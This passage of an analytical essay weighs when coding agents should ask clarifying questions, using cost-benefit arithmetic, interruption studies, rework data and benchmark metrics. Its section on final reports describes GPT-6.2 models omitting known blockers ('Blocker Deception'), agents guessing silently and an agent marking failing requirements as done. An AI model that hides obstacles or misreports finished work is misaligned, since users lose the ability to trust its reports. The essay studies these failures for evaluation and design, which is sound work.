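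Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the sessions are private. The company chose the measures and used a Claude model to classify Claude's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its data cover a single provider and a short period, and that product features such as plan mode may affect how often Claude asks. It would be unwise to apply the figures to another company's agent or to a current version of Claude Code, though none of these limits makes the figures themselves wrong.

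### Instructions that users do not see

Most of the text an agent receives doesn't come from the user. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studied five coding agents and found that their built-in instructions and tool descriptions can exceed 120,000 characters. That is about 84 times the length of the average real request in RealSWE. The amount of this text sent with each request grew by a factor of 7.8 in Codex and 2.3 in Claude Code between the earliest and latest releases studied. About 29% of updates changed the instructions or tools, so an agent may start asking questions more or less often after an update, even if its model stays the same.

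A product's design affects which questions its agent asks. For example, Claude Code's tool for multiple-choice questions suits a choice between two approaches better than an open question such as "What is this export for?" This may partly explain why choices are the largest group in Anthropic's table. The tool also has an optional time limit, so the agent can end up guessing if the user doesn't answer in time, though the user had a chance to prevent the guess.

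Permission prompts serve a different purpose from clarifying questions. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agents, lists the two separately, with permission covering running commands and editing files. The owner of the billing application could approve every edit without learning that the agent had chosen the 14-day rule. Experienced users also skip permission prompts more often. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them.

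Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, whereas OpenAI, in its developer guide and its explanation of the Model Spec, generally favours proceeding on reasonable assumptions when a mistake could be undone. OpenAI also includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for, so a model can do badly in its tests by asking too much.

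An agent following this guidance would rarely ask questions outside the riskiest cases. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would hardly ever interrupt anyone. Asking so rarely wouldn't be a fault as long as the agent stated its assumptions accurately, but the user would then depend entirely on its reports.

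### Obstacles missing from the final report

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". A blocker here is anything that prevents the model from doing the work as requested, which is broader than the planted gaps in HiL-Bench. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the report's summary that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

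Suppose the owner tells the agent to read the collection minimum from a settings file, but the file doesn't exist. The agent finds the figure 50 in old test data, uses it, and reports that the export now leaves out invoices below the minimum. The owner has no reason to suspect that the agent chose the figure, so from the owner's side this is no different from a silent guess.

But the agent has less excuse than when it misreads an ambiguous word. A model may settle on one meaning of "overdue" without detecting the other, so it has nothing to report. When a file is missing, the agent gets an error message and has to find a way around it. It only needs to mention what happened, without judging whether an expert would find the request unclear. These omissions are also easier to detect, because another program can compare the errors in the agent's log with its final message.

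The improvement from extra instructions suggests that the models can often report obstacles but don't do so reliably by default. Similarly, HiL-Dynamics found that Codex asked questions far more often under firmer instructions. But a company that uses the same models in its own scaffold doesn't benefit from the instructions in Codex unless its developers write similar ones.

OpenAI's tests don't show how often GPT-6.2 gives users misleading reports, and the models still took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. Even so, some early users were frustrated. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other people's reactions, and nobody has yet measured whether GPT-6.2 Astra misreads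 ordinary requests more often than its predecessor.

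## The cost of a question against the cost of a wrong guess

An agent may be right to ask seldom, because every question takes some of the user's time and many guesses turn out right. Gulati and colleagues treat the choice between asking and guessing as a case of value-of-information theory, which they trace to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Under this theory, information is worth obtaining only when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss from obtaining it.

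### The break-even point

Suppose that an agent has to settle one missing detail. Let p be the chance that its guess would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess, c the cost of a question, and f the chance that the answer would prevent the error. Guessing has an expected cost of p × L. Asking costs c for certain and leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − f) × L, because some answers don't help. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

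p × f × L > c

The break-even chance of error is c ÷ (f × L).

In the billing application, for example, suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the owner's time. A wrong patch takes 45, because the owner has to notice the fault, explain it and review the code again. (All times in minutes here and below are invented.) If the answer always resolves the ambiguity, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 6.7% chance (3 ÷ 45) of being wrong. If answers help only half the time, the threshold doubles to 13.3%.

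At 3 minutes per question and 45 per wrong guess, asking a question on every task would roughly break even on the requests in RealSWE. Kim and colleagues found that agents resolved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks when they got only a bare request. If one question per task recovered that whole loss, it would save an average of 0.064 × 45, or 2.9 minutes, about the same as the 3 minutes the question takes. An agent that could tell which of its guesses were likely to be wrong would do much better than one that always asked or never asked.

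The threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change:

| Situation | Cost of a question | Average loss from an error | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner answers at once, and review catches every error | 3 min | 45 min | 6.7% |
| As above, but answers help only half the time | 3 min | 45 min | 13.3% |
| Three in ten errors pass review and cost 10 hours each | 3 min | 211.5 min | 1.4% |
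| The owner is away for three hours | 15 min | 45 min | 33.3% |
| The agent adds the question to a message it is already sending | 1 min | 45 min | 2.2% |

In the third row, the average loss is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 600 = 211.5 minutes. Errors that pass review account for 85% of it, so the threshold depends mainly on the losses that are hardest to estimate.

The fourth row assumes that the agent stops work and that each hour of delay counts as 4 minutes of the owner's lost time. If the agent can write the CSV code while it waits, the delay matters little and the threshold falls back towards 6.7%. If nobody will ever answer, f is zero and no question is worth asking.

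If two of the three minutes per question go on switching attention to the agent and back, as in the last row, three separate questions take 9 minutes, but three in one message take 5. Suppose each of three guesses has a 4% chance of being wrong, and each error would need its own 45-minute correction. Each question would then save 1.8 minutes on average, so none is worth asking alone, but together they would save 5.4 minutes, slightly more than the 5 they take. However, an agent that waits to collect questions may get some answers too late to use them.

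The rule is only as good as the agent's estimate of p. An agent that identifies only one meaning of "overdue" sets p to zero and proceeds without asking, however large the loss from a wrong guess would be.

### What interruptions cost people

Research on interruptions gives some idea of c, though mostly not in minutes. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. First, 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and marked where one step ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be at a boundary most viewers had marked, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would be mid-step, such as while typing.

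Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised short videos and searched the web. A full-screen news item interrupted them at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment, or not at all. When it appeared, they had to pick a headline for it. Annoyance was 56% lower at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% lower than at random ones. The students also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort, and felt that the program respected their work more. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly.

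A coding agent usually can't see what its user is doing, so it can't reliably choose good moments to interrupt, but it can hold a minor question until the user returns to the session. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) cites evidence that deferring interruptions to better moments reduces their harm, which is another reason to group questions.

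In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) studied how interruptions affect time and stress. Their 48 participants played a human-resources manager answering emails, while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Some of the supervisor's questions were about human resources, and others were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a company party.

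| Condition | Minutes on the emails | Errors | Words per email | Stress (1–20) | Frustration (1–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 22.8 | 1.94 | 31.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Questions on the same subject | 20.3 | 1.93 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Questions on another subject | 20.6 | 1.84 | 30.2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Excluding the time spent on interruptions, interrupted participants did the emails about 10% faster and made no more errors, partly because they wrote less, but they felt more stressed and frustrated. Questions on the same subject as the emails were no easier on them, so an agent's question may be disruptive even when it concerns the project its user is working on.

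Mark and colleagues did not compare better and worse times to interrupt, and they found no extra time on the main task, although Gulati and colleagues cite this experiment as a measurement of the time people need to recover from badly timed interruptions. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports the reverse, with longer times but no effect on stress. Even the direction of the effect on time is therefore unsettled. None of these experiments involved people supervising a coding agent, and those people may be away from the keyboard or busy with several agents at once.

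### What late requirements cost

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues provide evidence about L from real projects. Their September 2026 study, summarised in *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), examines what happens when users state a requirement after the agent has started editing. They replayed the agents' edits in 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat* to see what code existed when each requirement arrived, and counted how many of the agent's lines disappeared over the next five edits. For comparison, they counted the same thing at up to three other points in the same session where the agent had a similar amount of code but no new requirement.

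On average, 57.5 lines were counted as lost after a late requirement, compared with 29.4 at the comparison points, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About three-quarters of these lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so agents were mostly replacing settled code. A different matching method lowered the ratio to 1.66 and widened the interval to 0.97 to 2.71, which just includes 1, or no difference. The line counts are also rough because reformatting or renaming can look like deletion. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines counted as lost had really been lost.

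This comparison can't show how much work an early question would have saved, since a user who asks for something new will cause more changes than one who doesn't. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which two agents did 25 tasks. In some runs the agents had an extra constraint from the start, and in others they learned of it only in a second round. They rewrote an average of 9.3 lines in the second round when the constraint came late, and 0.1 when they had known it from the start. But one of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote fewer lines in total over the two rounds when it learned the constraint late. Final correctness was 95.0% when the agents learned the constraint early and 92.9% when they learned it late, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

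So late information caused rework but did little lasting damage on these tasks. It may do more damage on longer ones. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how far agents stray from a specification that emerges over a long task.

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the agents always learned the constraint eventually. The experiment therefore covers only wrong guesses that somebody corrects, which are less harmful than those that go uncorrected. Lines of code also don't measure the user's time. An agent can replace 28 lines in seconds, but the user has to notice the problem, explain it and read the new version.

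*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work. In 90.5% of these episodes, the result was wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% needed an explicit correction from the user. In an example from *SWE-chat*, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even after repeated corrections, because it never checked its assumption.

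Developers can object only to errors they notice. None of these studies measures how often a wrong guess passes review or how much harm it causes later, although errors that went unnoticed made up most of the loss in the invented example. The studies also don't measure how many minutes a developer loses to an agent's question, or how needless questions affect trust. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and loss of trust as drawbacks of asking, but don't quantify them.

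### When a draft is better than a question

OpenAI's advice to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions makes sense when an error is easy to correct. Suppose the owner will open the export anyway. If the agent has misread "overdue", the owner sees a customer who is five days late, types "14 days" and looks at the new file, all in 4 minutes. A question takes 3 minutes, so the break-even chance of error is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Even an agent choosing blindly between two readings should produce the draft, since corrections would take 2 minutes on average. This no longer holds if producing the export also marks live invoices as "reminder sent".

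A draft may also get a better answer than a question. An owner who has never thought about the difference between one day and 14 might answer a question carelessly, but would see at once that a particular customer shouldn't be on the list. Jiang and colleagues classified 16% of late requirements as reactions to what the agent had built. They attributed another 82% to preference, and *The 2× Rework Tax* interprets these as requirements users could have stated at the start. That interpretation is too strong, because a transcript shows when a user stated a preference, not when the user formed it.

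*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) traces each requirement to the messages in which the developer stated it. Among 34 multi-session tasks, those with a larger share of requirements raised only in later sessions also had a larger share of their final code first written in those sessions (rank correlation 0.69). The developers were doing more than carrying out a plan from the first session, and even thorough questions at the start might not have drawn out the later requirements.

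Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking whether to retry would get a confident "yes". In the decision rule, f is close to zero here, and the agent should read the logs instead of asking.

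Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs. They examined 100 real sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, so an agent good at inference could have avoided about half of these follow-ups without asking. The rest would still have needed a question or a correction.

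Current agents are not good at finding requirements that the instruction leaves out. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each, all discoverable from the code, the records or experiments the agent could run. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five. Compared with a full specification, the partial instruction lowered the success rates of eight leading models by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though the models could submit up to four times and received feedback on what had gone wrong after each failure. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence raised their scores by 16 to 34 points over following it literally, but the scores remained well below those with a full specification. Many never opened the record they needed, or fixed the reported case but missed the general rule behind it.

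These tasks are close to the opposite of those in HiL-Bench, where the environment doesn't contain the answers, so an agent has to ask. An agent that learned its habits on one set would do badly on the other. The results support investigating before asking, but they don't support guessing, because the agents that failed had usually guessed when they could have looked for the answer.

### Notes, plans and proposed tests

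The break-even point of 6.7% assumes that an agent that doesn't ask will guess silently. If the agent can instead state the assumption behind its guess, which is better than guessing silently, asking is harder to justify.

Suppose that a note about the 14-day rule takes the owner half a minute to read, and that the owner reads it carefully 80% of the time. A wrong guess then costs 5 minutes if the owner reads the note and 45 if not, or 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 45 = 13 minutes on average. A note therefore costs 0.5 + 13p minutes, a silent guess 45p, and a question 3, provided that the answer always helps:

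| Chance that the guess is wrong | Silent guess | Declared assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 min | 0.6 min | 3 min |
| 10% | 4.5 min | 1.8 min | 3 min |
| 30% | 13.5 min | 4.4 min | 3 min |

The agent should now ask only when its guess has more than about a 19% chance of being wrong, and write a note when the chance is between 1.6% and 19%. But if the owner reads only one note in five, the threshold for asking falls back to 6.8%, close to its original value. Notes must also be true, and in SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests.

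A plan for approval presents the agent's decisions before it writes any code. It takes longer to read than a note, but correcting it takes less work because there is no code to redo. *The 2× Rework Tax* recommends plan mode and suggests that agents edit nothing until the user has stated the desired behaviour, the constraints and the motivation. Jiang and colleagues tested neither idea. Waiting for all three details would interrupt most tasks, since 88% of the real requests in RealSWE contained little beyond a problem statement. A plan can also list only the decisions that the agent has noticed, which may be why a plan mode did not close the gap in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

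The agent can also propose a test and ask the user whether it is right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) presents TiCoder, a tool that does this. TiCoder generates several programs and several tests, then shows the user a test that would help it choose between the programs. In one example, a function checks for "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", and TiCoder might ask whether it should return true for "aa_bb_cc". A user who expects exactly two sequences says no, and TiCoder drops every program that returns true for that input. The user can also answer "undefined", for instance if a test takes the square root of a negative number.

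For the invoice request, the test might be whether an invoice ten days late belongs in the export. The owner can answer without knowing that the application has two rules. A "no" eliminates the dashboard's rule but doesn't distinguish 14 days from 30. In a variant from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output, which gives the tool more information but takes the user more effort.

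Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with a simulated user and OpenAI's original Codex, an early code model that shares its name with the later agent. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, one question raised the share solved at the first attempt by 22.5 percentage points, and five questions raised it by 37.7. On HumanEval, the gains were 24.8 and 54.0 points. If each failure wastes 45 minutes, the first question on MBPP saves about 10 minutes on average, and the next four save an average of 1.7 minutes each, before counting the time spent answering. Those four would save time overall if the user took one minute to answer yes or no to each, but not if the user took three. A current model makes fewer mistakes on such problems, so it would gain less from each answer.

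Confirmed tests may also help with errors that would otherwise pass review. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The confirmed tests also stay in the project and can catch later mistakes. If a tool like this halved the share of errors that pass review in the invented example, from 30% to 15%, the average loss would fall from about 212 minutes to 128. However, a study of 15 people working on benchmark problems is limited evidence that a tool could achieve this. TiCoder, like ClarifyGPT, also misses any wrong assumption that all its programs share.

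### The price of a question in Ask-F1 and gain per question

Any score that penalises questions puts a price on them, even if nobody chose it deliberately. For Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of an agent's questions, a little algebra gives the price. Let B be the number of blockers, Q the number of questions and H the number that each resolve a new blocker. If no question repeats an earlier one:

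Ask-F1 = 2H ÷ (Q + B)

Asking another question adds 1 to Q and, if it succeeds, 1 to H. It raises the average score only if its chance of success is greater than H ÷ (Q + B), which is half the current Ask-F1.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 of 57.5% on the database queries in HiL-Bench, so another question would have raised its score only if it had more than a 29% chance of finding a blocker. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 22.3%, which gives a threshold of 11%. If a question takes 3 minutes of the user's time and finding a blocker always prevents an error, these thresholds are right when an error wastes about 10 and 27 minutes, respectively. Ask-F1 therefore sets a higher threshold for the next question when an agent is already asking well, although the user's time is worth the same in both cases.

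Another question raises an agent's gain per question only if it gains more than the agent's earlier questions did on average, so the threshold is highest for the most selective agents. The measure can therefore favour the wrong agent. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a better gain per question when its prompt described the user as a busy executive than when it described a supervisor waiting to answer.

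But the supervisor version's 142 extra questions raised the average share of checkpoints passed by another 8.9 points. Over 300 runs, that equals about 27 complete tasks, or one for every five questions. At 3 minutes each, the extra questions take about 16 minutes per task gained. A user who loses 45 minutes on every failed task should therefore prefer the supervisor version, and one who loses 10 minutes should prefer the executive version, whereas choosing by gain per question would lead both users to the same version.

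Neither metric includes L. Suppose two agents each ask two good questions about the invoice request, which has three real gaps. Both learn what "overdue" means, but the first also learns the collection minimum, while the second learns whether the export may mark invoices. Both have an Ask-F1 of 80%, and a benchmark that requires all three answers would fail both. But the first may mark live invoices, and those customers would then never get a reminder, while the second delivers a list with some small invoices that the owner can delete.

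Pu and colleagues leave valuing users' time, and a full cost-benefit analysis, to future work. A score based on the decision rule would add up the losses that an agent's questions prevent and subtract the minutes the questions take. Annotators could estimate the loss from each gap when they plant it. Measuring the minutes would require experiments with developers using coding agents.
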